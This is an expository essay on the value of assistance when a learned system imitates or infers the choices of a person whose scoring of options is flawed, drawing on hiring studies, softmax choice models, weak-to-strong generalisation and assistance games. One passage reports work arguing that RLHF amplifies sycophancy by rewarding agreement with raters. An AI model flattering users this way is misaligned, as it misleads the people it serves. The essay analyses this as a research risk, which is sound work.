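# How much a learned assistant can gain when the person it learns from scores options imperfectly

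## What is compared when a learned system takes over a person's choices

Machine-learning systems now make, or help to make, many choices that people used to make alone, and they are often trained on records of what people chose before. Hiring is a familiar setting, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million job applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. A learned system can apply one person's judgement consistently to every application, but it can also carry over that person's mistakes. How much an employer gains by handing over the choice therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the person was making, so the kinds need separate names.

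### Score, true value and where the value goes missing

Suppose a manager has five applications and can interview one applicant. The manager has some notion of a good applicant, probably never written down, which amounts to a rating for each application. This rating is the *score*, S. The *true value*, V, is how good the applicant is by the standard that counts for the decision. S can differ from V for ordinary reasons. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, mention an ethnographic study of elite professional-services firms whose recruiters favoured people who shared their hobbies, such as squash.

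With invented numbers, the desk might look like this:

| Applicant | Score S | True value V | Does the manager read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | no |
| B | 8 | 7 | yes |
| C | 6 | 9 | no |
| D | 5 | 4 | yes |
| E | 3 | 2 | yes |

C is the best option. The *scorer's choice* is the option with the highest score of all those available. Here that is A, an application the manager never gets to. B scores highest of the three the manager reads, but it is late in the day, and the manager picks D.

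So the manager ends up with 4 when 9 was available, and this shortfall of 5 has three parts. *Scoring loss* is the true value of the best option minus that of the scorer's choice, 9 − 6 = 3. *Search loss* comes from considering only some of the options. It is the true value of the scorer's choice minus that of the highest-scoring application the manager read, 6 − 7 = −1. This is a small gain, because the manager overrates A and happened not to see it. *Noise loss* comes from failing to pick the highest-scoring option considered, and is the true value of that option minus that of the one picked, 7 − 4 = 3. The three losses always add up to the whole shortfall. Scoring loss is never negative, because no option has a higher true value than the best one, but search loss and noise loss can be positive or negative when S and V disagree. *Regret* is the total shortfall over a run of choices, compared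 with always taking the best option.

Search and noise also affect each other. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri worked with the human-resources officers of a large European company. The officers aimed to spend a minute on each candidate, chose the order of the pile themselves (by surname, say), and sometimes searched all of it and sometimes only part. The researchers then simulated a screener who picks 6 candidates out of 120. They modelled fatigue as random error added to a "truthful score" between 0 and 1. In one version, the standard deviation of the error grew by 0.005 with each candidate, reaching about 0.6 by the end of the pile. Where outstanding candidates were rare, a tiring screener who stopped at the first six above a middling or higher pass mark chose better people than one who read everyone. The simulation assumes that the underlying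 score is right, which rules out scoring loss, and its fatigue pattern is also assumed, not measured. Still, it shows that when a screener tires, reading more candidates can add more loss from noise than it removes from incomplete search.

### The softmax rule

Researchers who learn from human choices mostly describe noise with one formula, the *softmax* or *Boltzmann* rule. The probability that a person picks option *a* rises with the exponential of β times its score:

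$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, S(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, S(b))}$$

The sum runs over the options the person considers. The number β, zero or larger, measures how closely the choices follow the scores. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) says that every option is equally likely at β = 0, and that the probability of choosing the top option approaches 1 as β grows without limit. If two applicants' scores are one point apart, the higher-scoring one gets the interview about 52% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

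*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which derives the softmax formula from axioms, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. One attraction is that the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their scores, whatever the other options are. A cruder rule, ε-greedy, lacks this property. Under it, a person takes the top option except for a fixed share of purely random picks. If a fifth of the picks are random, the better of two applicants is chosen 9 times as often as the other. Adding a much weaker third applicant raises that to 13 times, though nothing about the first two has changed. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead derives softmax by assuming that the person does well enough on average and as little as possible beyond that (the principle of maximum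 entropy). The more error "well enough" allows, the lower β is.

There are rivals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which a random disturbance shifts the value of each option and the person then takes the maximum. (Softmax is the special case where the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution.)

β means nothing apart from the scale of the scores. Double every score and halve β, and every probability stays where it was. Hence the remark in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that estimating β takes some known reward to calibrate against.

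The choice of function in the exponent matters more for the present question. A modeller who puts V there assumes that all mistakes are noise, because the best option is then always the most likely pick. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the simulated person chooses by softmax over a current *estimate* of the reward, and the true reward is a separate function that the estimate approaches with experience. With S in the exponent, a person who reads every application gets closer to the scorer's choice as β rises, and in the table that choice is A, not C. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes what can happen when a modeller overlooks this distinction. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's comparisons between its outputs.) If a single fixed β represents the overall noisiness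 of the feedback, the learned reward may fit artefacts of the raters' biases.

### What makes a score wrong

We can call the manager's scoring poor only if we have a V that comes from outside the manager's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. The manager's records are consistent with wanting exactly the applicants picked and choosing perfectly, but also with wanting the reverse and getting every choice wrong. Deciding between these accounts requires an assumption about what the person wants or how the person errs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

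Economists have sometimes adopted the accommodating reading deliberately. The theory of revealed preference, which *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) traces to Paul Samuelson in 1938, treats what people buy as the evidence for what they prefer. If the score defines value, S and V are the same function and scoring loss is zero. A system could still avoid some of the manager's lapses and consider some applications the manager would have left unread. If every pick defines value, neither of these would count as an improvement.

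Studies that do find fault with a scorer take their standard from one of three places.

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company that rejected 95% of applicants at the initial résumé screen. They took V to be an outcome measured later, whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. For S, they trained a model to predict whom the recruiters would interview, and it ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time. Among applicants who were interviewed, this reconstructed score barely predicted who was hired, and the relation was, if anything, slightly negative. Li and colleagues also trained a second model on hiring outcomes. Where the two models disagreed, the company had hired 5–8% of the applicants ranked higher by the recruiter model and 17–20% of those ranked higher by the outcome model.

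That is strong evidence of a gap between S and V, but V here is measured by whether the company hired the applicant. Managers make that decision and have biases of their own, and Li and colleagues say they have no truly objective measure of quality. They had job-performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data. The evidence therefore shows that the recruiters' scores fell short when judged against the company's later hiring decisions, but it doesn't establish that the recruiters picked worse workers.

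A learned system's choices can be compared with the person's own considered judgement. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a work on expert systems for medicine, distinguishes how we wish we could make decisions from how we make them. People accept certain rules of consistent choice on reflection but break them in practice. On this view, a system that encodes a specialist's knowledge and applies the rules faithfully could let specialists benefit from what they already know. This standard suits choices that no later event will prove right or wrong, such as how to spend a free day. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which of the person's judgements was the considered one.

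*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) simulates people who plan a day trip or manage a stock of goods. The experimenters write the reward function, so they know V exactly, though only for the simulated person. Experiments with real participants can make the payoff similarly clear if the researchers tell participants how they will score the answers, but often they don't. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for anyone to work out the right answer.

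Hullman and colleagues point out that the fair comparison is with the best decision on the information available at the time, and this applies to all three standards. Someone who takes an umbrella on a good forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. "The best option" therefore has to mean the option with the highest *expected* true value given what was knowable. If an applicant who looked excellent on paper later moved abroad, the manager was unlucky, and the outcome is no evidence about the scoring.

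### What the system does, and what to compare it with

Under *automation*, a learned system makes the choice for the person. Under *advice*, it makes a suggestion and the person decides. De Peuter and Kaski have in mind suggestions of the form "have you considered doing" this or that. The person can reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

Systems also differ in what they learn. *Imitation* means learning to predict what the person would choose and then doing the same. *Reward inference* means estimating the person's goals from their behaviour and pursuing those goals. Both differ from training on outcomes, though people easily confuse them in hiring. Li and colleagues report that one common way to build a screening algorithm is to predict the recruiter's decision to interview. They did not build their own models this way because it confuses a decision with the quality of that decision.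 They estimate that 32% of the applicants chosen by their standard outcome-trained model would be hired, against 10% of those the recruiters chose. This difference is not evidence for imitation, because the model was trained on how the interviews turned out.

The *value of assistance* is the expected true value with the assistant minus the expected true value without it. *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren, 2023) defines the term for robots that lose track of their position, as the expected cost of a route without help minus the expected cost with it. This definition follows the older notion of the value of information. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) likewise counts every reward from the perspective of whoever receives the help.

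The value of assistance can be negative. In the earlier example, the manager reads B, D and E and picks among them by softmax. At β = 0.2, the expected true value of the pick is about 5.2. A system that had learned the manager's scores exactly and applied them to all five applications would interview A, worth 6, so its value of assistance is about 0.8. If the manager is more careful, with β = 0.5, the expected true value of the unaided pick rises to about 6.2, and the same system does slightly worse than the manager.

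We can judge a system against three baselines: the unaided person (5.2 or 6.2 here), the scorer's choice (6), and the best option (9). Comparing it only with the unaided person shows the value of assistance but not its source. If the system only matches the scorer's choice, any gain came from applying the person's own scoring more consistently or more widely. If it does better, either it got information about V from somewhere other than the scores, or it departed from the scores and was lucky.

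Real data seldom include all three. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, the unaided baseline is recorded, and the model of the recruiters' decisions roughly indicates the scorer's choice. The best option is unknown because the company never interviewed most applicants.

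## Why a perfect copy of a person's scoring keeps its errors

Suppose a system has learned a person's score S exactly, looks at every option and always takes the one with the highest score. Because it skips no option and makes no mistakes in picking the highest score, it removes two of the three losses that make up the person's shortfall, search loss and noise loss, but leaves scoring loss unchanged. The value of assistance is therefore the person's average search loss plus their average noise loss. Once the system has learned S, more records of the person's choices cannot increase this value.

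### Four options, scored two ways

In this invented example, a person chooses among the same four options many times. The last two columns show what happens if the person badly overrates D.

| Option | True value V | Score S | Share of picks | Score S, D overrated | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 15% | 6 | 14% |
| B | 8 | 9 | 60% | 9 | 30% |
| C | 5 | 7 | 20% | 7 | 16% |
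| D | 1 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 40% |

With the original scores, the person averages 0.15 × 10 + 0.60 × 8 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 7.35. The system takes B every time and gets 8. The best option is worth 10, so the person falls short by 2.65 on average. Automation removes 0.65 of that shortfall and leaves the 2 lost to scoring errors.

When the person overrates D, their average falls to 5.0. The system now picks D every time and gets 1. The scoring loss grows to 9, and the search and noise losses together come to −4, because the person chose inconsistently and picked another option 60% of the time. Picking at random would average 6, which is more than either the person or the system gets.

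As D's score rises, the person picks D slightly more often, so their results gradually get worse. The system's result stays at 8 until D's score passes 9, then drops to 1. The system's result depends only on which option scores highest, so the person's overrating of C does not lower it. Developers who optimise a language model against a score learned from raters face a similar risk. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, argues that if raters favour answers that affirm their own stance, the learned reward will favour agreement too.

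Some theoretical work rules this out by assumption. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) allows personal opinion to distort people's ratings, but assumes that the best action still gets the highest rating on average, which makes scoring loss zero. The assumption may be reasonable for many tasks, but a guarantee that depends on it doesn't cover a rater who, on average, rates a worse action highest.

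The picks alone don't show how the 0.65 divides between search and noise. The person may look at all four options every time and slip on 40% of occasions. Or they may never slip but overlook B on 40% of occasions, then take C if they notice it, and so on down the scores. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that when search is incomplete, people may choose an option because they are unaware of a better one. They propose recording people's provisional choices while they are still thinking. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, ran an experiment of this kind in which the options were sums of money written as strings of additions and subtractions. Most participants worked through the options one at a time and stopped at the first that was good enough. A system that did all the arithmetic would recover everything they lost by stopping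 early, because they already prefer more money to less.

Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call a zone that is shorter, wider and roughly oval. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical robot umpire that learns from these calls. The robot could call identical pitches the same way every time, which no human umpire manages, but it would still use the oval zone instead of the one in the rule book.

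Software trained to predict radiologists' readings seems likely to learn only some of their biases. Kleinberg et al. argue that it will automate all of them, and they point out that radiologists get tired, ignore how common a condition is, and sometimes expect a positive X-ray after a run of negative ones. If the system receives only the image, it has no record of the earlier X-rays, so an expectation that leans one way after negatives and the other way after positives should largely average out in training, as noise does. Neglect of base rates affects the same image in the same way every time, so the system will learn it as part of the score. Fatigue will be partly learned if tired radiologists mostly miss things, because some of that error will remain after averaging.

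### Two worlds with the same choices

Even a cleverer system can't tell from choices alone that the person underrates A and that it should pick A instead. The person could have the original scores of 6, 9, 7 and 2 in either of two worlds. In World 1, these scores are also the true values. In World 2, the true values are 10, 8, 5 and 1, as in the table. The person has the same scores in both worlds, overlooks the same options and slips equally often, so they pick the four options 15, 60, 20 and 5% of the time in both.

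A system trained only on those picks receives the same data in either world, so it learns the same rule. If the rule is to take B, the system gets 9 in World 1, which is the best available, and 8 in World 2. If the rule is to take A, it gets 6 in World 1 and 10 in World 2. Any other departure from the scorer's top choice may also gain value in some world, but it always loses value in a world where V equals S.

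A designer might still prefer A, which has the higher expected value if the designer gives World 2 a probability of more than 60%. But the designer would need evidence other than the picks to support that probability. Any given record of picks is as likely in one world as in the other, so a million more picks would not change the designer's probability.

The scorer's choice, B, could still be the worst of the four options. In a third possible world, true value runs opposite to the scores, say 4, 1, 3 and 8. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that choices cannot exclude this world either. Favouring B relies on the belief that people's scores mostly go up when value does, which is sensible but can't be derived from the choice records.

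Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a version of the argument for a person who learns from experience. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability, and updates their beliefs after every result. A biased user registers a real success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*. To this user, an option that truly succeeds with probability μ looks like one that succeeds with probability

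$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, in a world where ν is the real success rate, would produce any given sequence of choices with exactly the same probability as the biased user. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two users apart from 10,000 simulated histories of each, up to 800 choices long, and accuracy stayed at 50%. An observer who also saw the payoffs could distinguish them.

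The bias in this theorem often doesn't harm the final choice. Whenever *u* is larger than *v*, the formula keeps the options in their true order, and the user should eventually settle on the best one. The bias does harm when the user gets the results backwards more often than not. With *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.9, an option that succeeds 80% of the time seems to succeed 34% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time seems to succeed 55% of the time. The theorem proves that a system can't detect such a bias from choices, but it doesn't show that people commonly have one this bad.

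Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias separately, as a tendency to discount failures of an option the user already expects to do well. Simulated users with this bias could get stuck on an inferior option permanently, and in one simulation they had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. Whether choices alone can reveal this bias is still an open question.

Economists have a related result. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, treats behaviour as depending on what people want, how much they discount the future, and what they expect each action to lead to. Many combinations of the three produce the same behaviour, so an analyst who makes a wrong assumption about discounting or expectations can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about what people want. The mistake may show up only when conditions change and the model's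 predictions fail.

### How an inexact copy can beat the scorer

The limit applies to a perfect copy of S, but an imperfect copy can do better by luck. If the person overrates D at 10, a system that mistakenly learns that score as 8 will pick B and get 8, while the exact copy will pick D and get 1. A developer who compared the two systems by how accurately they had learned the person's scores would choose the worse one.

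An imperfect copy can also do better for a reason. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model (the student) learns from labels that a weaker model (the teacher) has produced, and it sometimes outperforms the teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves an inequality for the case where the true function is among those the student is able to learn:

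$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The student's and teacher's errors are both measured against the truth, and misfit is the student's error against the teacher's labels. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

In the example with four options, suppose true value rises in a straight line with some measurable feature of the options, and the student can learn only scores that follow a straight line in that feature. The line closest to the person's scores of 6, 9, 7 and 2 gives A 8.2, B 7.1, C 5.5 and D 3.3. The student picks A and gets the full 10. The person's scores have a total squared error of 22 and the student's have 9.6. The difference, 12.4, equals the total squared disagreement between the two sets of scores. The student did better than the person because it was restricted to straight lines in the right feature, and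 that restriction did not come from the person's scores.

The same student does badly when D's score is 10. Total squared error still falls, from 102 to about 97, as the theorem guarantees. But the closest line now slopes the wrong way, so the student picks D and gets 1. The inequality concerns accuracy across all the options, so a student can become more accurate overall and still rank the wrong option first.

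Later work extends the result but adds conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, carry it over to classification. Their main theorem requires that the student can also learn any blend of two functions it can learn, and they note that this may fail in most practical scenarios. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses a form of the inequality with an extra residual term, which guarantees improvement only when the disagreement is larger than the residual. The residual vanishes in an ideal case, but the ideal teacher that defines this case is generally impossible to compute. So a developer who sees a student disagree with its teacher can't assume that the student is right.

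### Variation that is not error

So far, we have also assumed that the person's less frequent picks are slips, but they can be correct choices. Suppose the options are lunches, and on four days out of five the person would enjoy B one point more than A, while on the fifth day they would enjoy A nine points more than B. They choose correctly every day, and so pick B 80% of the time. A system that treats this as a noisy preference for B will serve B every day. Compared with that, serving A every day would gain an average of 1 point per day, and letting the person choose would gain 1.8. The entire 1.8-point gain comes from the days when the person picks A, which the system treated as noise.

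Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time will tell* that when choices vary, nobody can infer preferences from them without assuming something about how the variation arises. Choice data can't test that assumption separately, because any test would require knowing the preferences already. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a related result for people whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero with practice. An observer of their choices can, in general, learn only which action they prefer in each situation. To learn how they rank the other actions, the observer has to assume a noise model such as softmax.

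### Christiano on mimicry and mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, who writes about keeping AI systems under human control, supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and thinks it remains wide open. The table already predicts the person perfectly, so prediction can't be improved, and a perfectly accurate model, he writes, gets us to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines what behaviour to keep and what to throw out.

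A perfect mimic picks each option as often as the person does, so it earns 7.35 in the four-option example. Even earning 8 requires a model of the person's mistakes, in which the less frequent picks are slips. When the person overrates D, the same model lowers the result from 5.0 to 1. Earning 10 requires a different model, in which the person underrates A.

Christiano expects good models of mistakes to be very hard to write. The existing models he describes are simple ones that assume random errors in what the person observes, or random choices that lean towards better actions. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) goes further and represents separate errors in the goal a person has in mind, in the plan and in the action, though it considers only a fixed set of possible goals. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals is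 any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Developers also can't train such a model in the usual way, because they can check a prediction of behaviour against what the person did, but they have no record of which actions were mistakes.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks. When people drive from one place to another, they behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doesn't expect that to hold for designing a city or running a company.

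A system whose only evidence is a person's behaviour needs a model of that person's mistakes to improve on their choices, but a system with other evidence may not. The hiring model that Li and colleagues built did better than the recruiters, by their estimates, without any account of how recruiters go wrong, because it was trained on outcomes. The student that picked A also did better than its teacher without anyone writing down the teacher's errors, though its restriction to straight lines partly served the same purpose.

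### Evidence about value from outside the choices

Some extra data improve the estimate of S without reducing scoring loss. Response times are an example. People tend to decide faster when they see a large difference between two options, and *Time will tell* shows that response times can reveal preferences without any assumption about the noise. If the noise is symmetric, they can even reveal preferences between options for which no choice data exist. Provisional choices help to distinguish what a person dislikes from what they never noticed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists observations from additional environments as one way to narrow down which rewards could explain someone's behaviour. But the person in World 1 and the person in World 2 could match exactly on all of these data, so a system needs information that depends on V to tell the two worlds apart.

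Later outcomes are the most direct source of a standard, provided they measure the right thing. Kleinberg et al. note that developers of software for detecting knee pain usually train it to predict a clinician's judgement, and that clinicians more often miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. Training the software on patients' own reports of pain would avoid relying on the clinician's judgement. Sometimes a rule fixes the standard, as in baseball's strike zone, and sometimes a known payoff does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Once the reward is known, the analyst can use the player's choices to infer what the player believes.

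Where value depends on what a person would want on reflection, developers can ask them. In an audit of Facebook that Kleinberg et al. describe, the algorithm that orders people's feeds ranked posts by friends of another race lower. Yet the users valued the two groups of posts about equally when researchers surveyed their deliberate preferences. Such surveys are too expensive to run on everyone, but a small one can show where clicks mislead, and developers can then apply the correction to similar users and posts. Kleinberg et al. also suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. Large differences suggest where the quick behaviour is a poor guide. The slower behaviour is probably less biased, but it may still be biased, and correcting the remaining bias requires an explicit psychological model.

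Research on particular mistakes can provide part of such a model. People click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, and search engineers used the measurements to improve their rankings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* similarly reinterprets people's stated preferences, but only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. It reports better reward learning even when it detects the biases imperfectly. The method relies on the psychologists' judgement about what counts as less rational, so any errors in that judgement limit how well it works.

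Finally, an observer can intervene by making an option fail repeatedly and watching what the user does next, as Biechy and colleagues did in simulations. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while one with strong confirmation bias keeps returning to it. When the observer also forced the user to stay with the option during the test, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types well. When the observer waited for the user to pick the option freely, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had 40% fewer failures imposed on them. The method cannot detect every kind of bias. However many failures the observer imposes, a user who sometimes misses successes but never mistakes a failure for a success looks the same as an unbiased user whose options succeed less often. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and they say that nobody should fabricate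 outcomes outside a simulation. They also caution that identifying a bias does not correct it.

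## How the value of assistance is defined and what it assumes about the person

Most formal models of assistance assume that the person knows what they want and the assistant doesn't. The assistant therefore loses value only while it is working out the goal, not because the person scores options wrongly. Several of these models come with guarantees about how large that loss can be. Whether a guarantee still holds when the person scores options badly depends on what the model assumes the person knows.

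### Guessing a hidden goal

In the model of Fern and colleagues, a person begins each task with one goal from a known list, such as cooking a dish or reaching a folder on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. They take turns acting, and the assistant tries to maximise the total reward.

To do this, the assistant needs to know how likely each goal is at the start, and how likely the person is to take each action given each goal. Suppose someone is equally likely to be heading for the kitchen or the storeroom. If people bound for the kitchen turn left 90% of the time and people bound for the storeroom turn left 20% of the time, a left turn raises the probability of the kitchen from 50% to 82%. If this person mixes up the two turnings, so that the percentages are swapped, a left turn lowers it to 18%.

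The general model allows for mistakes, because the person's way of acting "need not be optimal in any sense". But it takes a model of those mistakes as given, and Christiano expects that model to be very hard to write. When Fern and colleagues built working assistants, they had to learn how each user behaved, which they sped up by assuming in advance that users were close to rational.

Even with all this information, finding the best assistant is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method. In the hard cases used for the proof, the assistant can learn almost nothing about the goal from the person's actions until it is too late to help.

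*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) adds three assumptions that make the problem easier. The person copes competently without help, recognises and accepts any help that suits their goal, and loses nothing when the assistant offers the wrong help. Before each step, the assistant prepares for one action the person might take, for example by opening a door. If the person thinks that action is good, they take it and gain a point. Otherwise they carry on as they would have without help. An assistant that knew the goal would gain the person a point at every step, so an assistant's regret is the number of offers the person rejects.

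Fern and Tadepalli studied a *myopic* assistant, which never plans ahead. It keeps a list of the goals that fit the person's actions so far, and makes the offer that suits the most probable group of them. They proved that its expected regret is at most the entropy of the goals:

$$H = -\sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 p(g)$$

Here *p*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g* at the start. With eight equally likely goals, each has probability 1/8 and the entropy is 3. In a 20-step task, this assistant therefore earns at least 17 of the 20 possible points.

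The proof works because every rejection at least halves the probability of the goals still on the list. Suppose the assistant's offer suits five of the eight goals. A rejection rules out those five and leaves three. If the best available offer suits only three goals and the person rejects it, the action they take instead can also suit at most three, because the assistant would otherwise have offered that action. Again, at most three goals remain. Eight goals become at most four after one rejection, at most two after the second and one after the third, at which point the assistant knows the goal.

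The bound is lower when some goals are much more common than others. If one of the eight goals accounts for 93% of tasks and the others for 1% each, the entropy is about 0.56, so the assistant averages at most about one wrong offer every two tasks. A false belief about the goals raises the bound. If the assistant assumes these lopsided probabilities when all eight goals are equally likely, the bound is about 5.8. If it gives the person's actual goal a probability of zero, there is no bound. Assuming that all goals are equally likely is a safe default, because regret then never exceeds the logarithm of the number of goals, which is 3 for eight goals and about 10 for a thousand. Fern and Tadepalli describe tasks in which every assistant's expected regret is at least half of this logarithm.

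All of these results count the offers that the person accepts, and the person decides what is acceptable. If someone wrongly believes that a longer route to the kitchen is the shortest, and the assistant opens every door along it, the person accepts each time and regret is zero. The proof doesn't depend on whether the person is right, so the bound still holds for a flawed scorer, but it then limits only the number of rejected offers, not the true value lost on the detour. The assumption that the person is competent connects rejected offers to lost value, and Fern and Tadepalli leave irrational users to later work.

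The assumption that wrong offers have no cost is also optimistic. Microsoft's animated paperclip is one of Fern and Tadepalli's examples of a system that leaves the final decision to the user, and many of its users would have said that its wrong offers did have a cost. Fern and colleagues are more careful and write only that a wrong offer adds no *physical* cost.

### Deciding when help is worth giving

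Help is often scarce in robotics, so researchers estimate its value to decide where to use it. Amuzig and colleagues consider a drone that can help a lost robot only once, either by escorting it back to its planned route or by telling it where it is. They use a cost map and an estimate of how fast the robot's position error grows to compute the expected saving from helping at each point on the route. In simulations of the escort on 100 random maps, each with 15 possible places to help, the place with the highest estimated saving was the best one 60% of the time, and the best place was among the top three estimates 92% of the time. The estimates stayed accurate when the assumed growth of the error was wrong by up to 25%. *Offline Task Assistance Planning on a Graph* (2024) notes that such measures cover help at only one point along the route.

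The robot in this work follows a fixed route and does not compare routes. *Value of Assistance for Grasping* (Masarwy, Goshen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the case of a flawed scorer. One robot, the actor, has to pick up an object without being able to see how it is positioned. Another robot, the helper, can send it a sensor reading. The two may hold different beliefs about the object's position. The actor chooses the grasp that looks best according to its own belief. The helper uses its own belief to estimate the chance of success of the grasp the actor would choose with the reading, and of the grasp it would choose without it. The value of assistance is the first estimate minus the second. The actor's estimate plays the role of the imperfect score, and the helper's estimate stands in for true value, though the helper can also be wrong.

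As in the hiring example, this value can be negative. Suppose one grasp works 80% of the time on an upright object and 20% of the time on one lying flat, and a second grasp has the reverse success rates. The helper is certain that the object is upright. The actor is 70% confident that it is, and is about to use the first grasp. If the helper knows that the actor will misread a camera picture as showing a flat object, it can predict that sending the picture would make the actor switch grasps, cutting the chance of success from 80% to 20%. Free information can lower a decision-maker's expected success only if they misinterpret it. Masarwy and colleagues' procedure therefore sends a reading only if its estimated value is above zero.

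Their experiments didn't test this kind of disagreement because both robots started with the same belief. The gain did depend on who received the help. Across five objects in the laboratory, the reading with the highest estimated value raised the chance of success by an average of about 0.2 when the actor used any of three rules for interpreting laser measurements. This closed about a quarter of the gap between the actor's first choice and the best grasp. With two other rules, which compared only the object's silhouette or outline in camera images, the average gain was zero.

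### Assistance games

The person in Fern and Tadepalli's model ignores the assistant except to accept or reject its offers. In an *assistance game*, the person knows that the assistant is watching and can choose actions partly to inform it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who published it in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

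In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns and share one reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, represented by a parameter θ that only the person observes. Both players know the initial probability of each value of θ, so the person can work out what the robot will believe after any action.

Suppose a cook wants one of two dishes, and the robot considers them equally likely. The cook can start with onions, which are worth 2, but the robot learns nothing from this because both dishes need them. The cook can instead start with a spice that only the chosen dish needs, which is worth 1. The robot then fetches the remaining ingredients for one dish, which are worth 4 if it is the right dish and 0 if it isn't. Starting with onions yields 2 + 2 = 4 on average, and starting with the spice yields 1 + 4 = 5. A cook working alone would choose the onions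 and get 2, so the value of assistance is 5 - 2 = 3. It would be 4 if the robot knew the dish from the beginning. The difference of 1 is the value the cook gives up by starting with the spice to show the robot which dish to make. The robot can infer the dish this way only if it knows that the cook would have picked a different spice for the other dish.

Some versions avoid this drawback because the person's actions don't change the world and can only inform the assistant. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) follows Shah and colleagues in calling such games *communicative*. It studies an assistant that gets no information about the reward until some later time. Until then, the assistant has to avoid closing off outcomes the person may turn out to want.

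According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistant of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. Both methods learn from a person who knows θ, which determines the true reward, so scoring loss is zero by definition. If a cook were instead mistaken about which dish they would enjoy, they would start with the wrong spice, and the robot would fetch the remaining ingredients for the wrong dish.

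Some work relaxes this assumption. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person acts on a noisy version of their own utility, and the robot knows the noise model. This allows for noise loss but not scoring loss. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still finding out what they like. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers the user's biases. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) also deals with users whose reasoning is limited.

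### The 2026 value-of-assistance function

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how well a person and an assistant can learn to play an assistance game over many rounds. In each round, the person observes a preference θ and acts. The assistant sees only the action, then responds, and both receive the same reward. The preference can change between rounds, but not in reaction to how the two have played.

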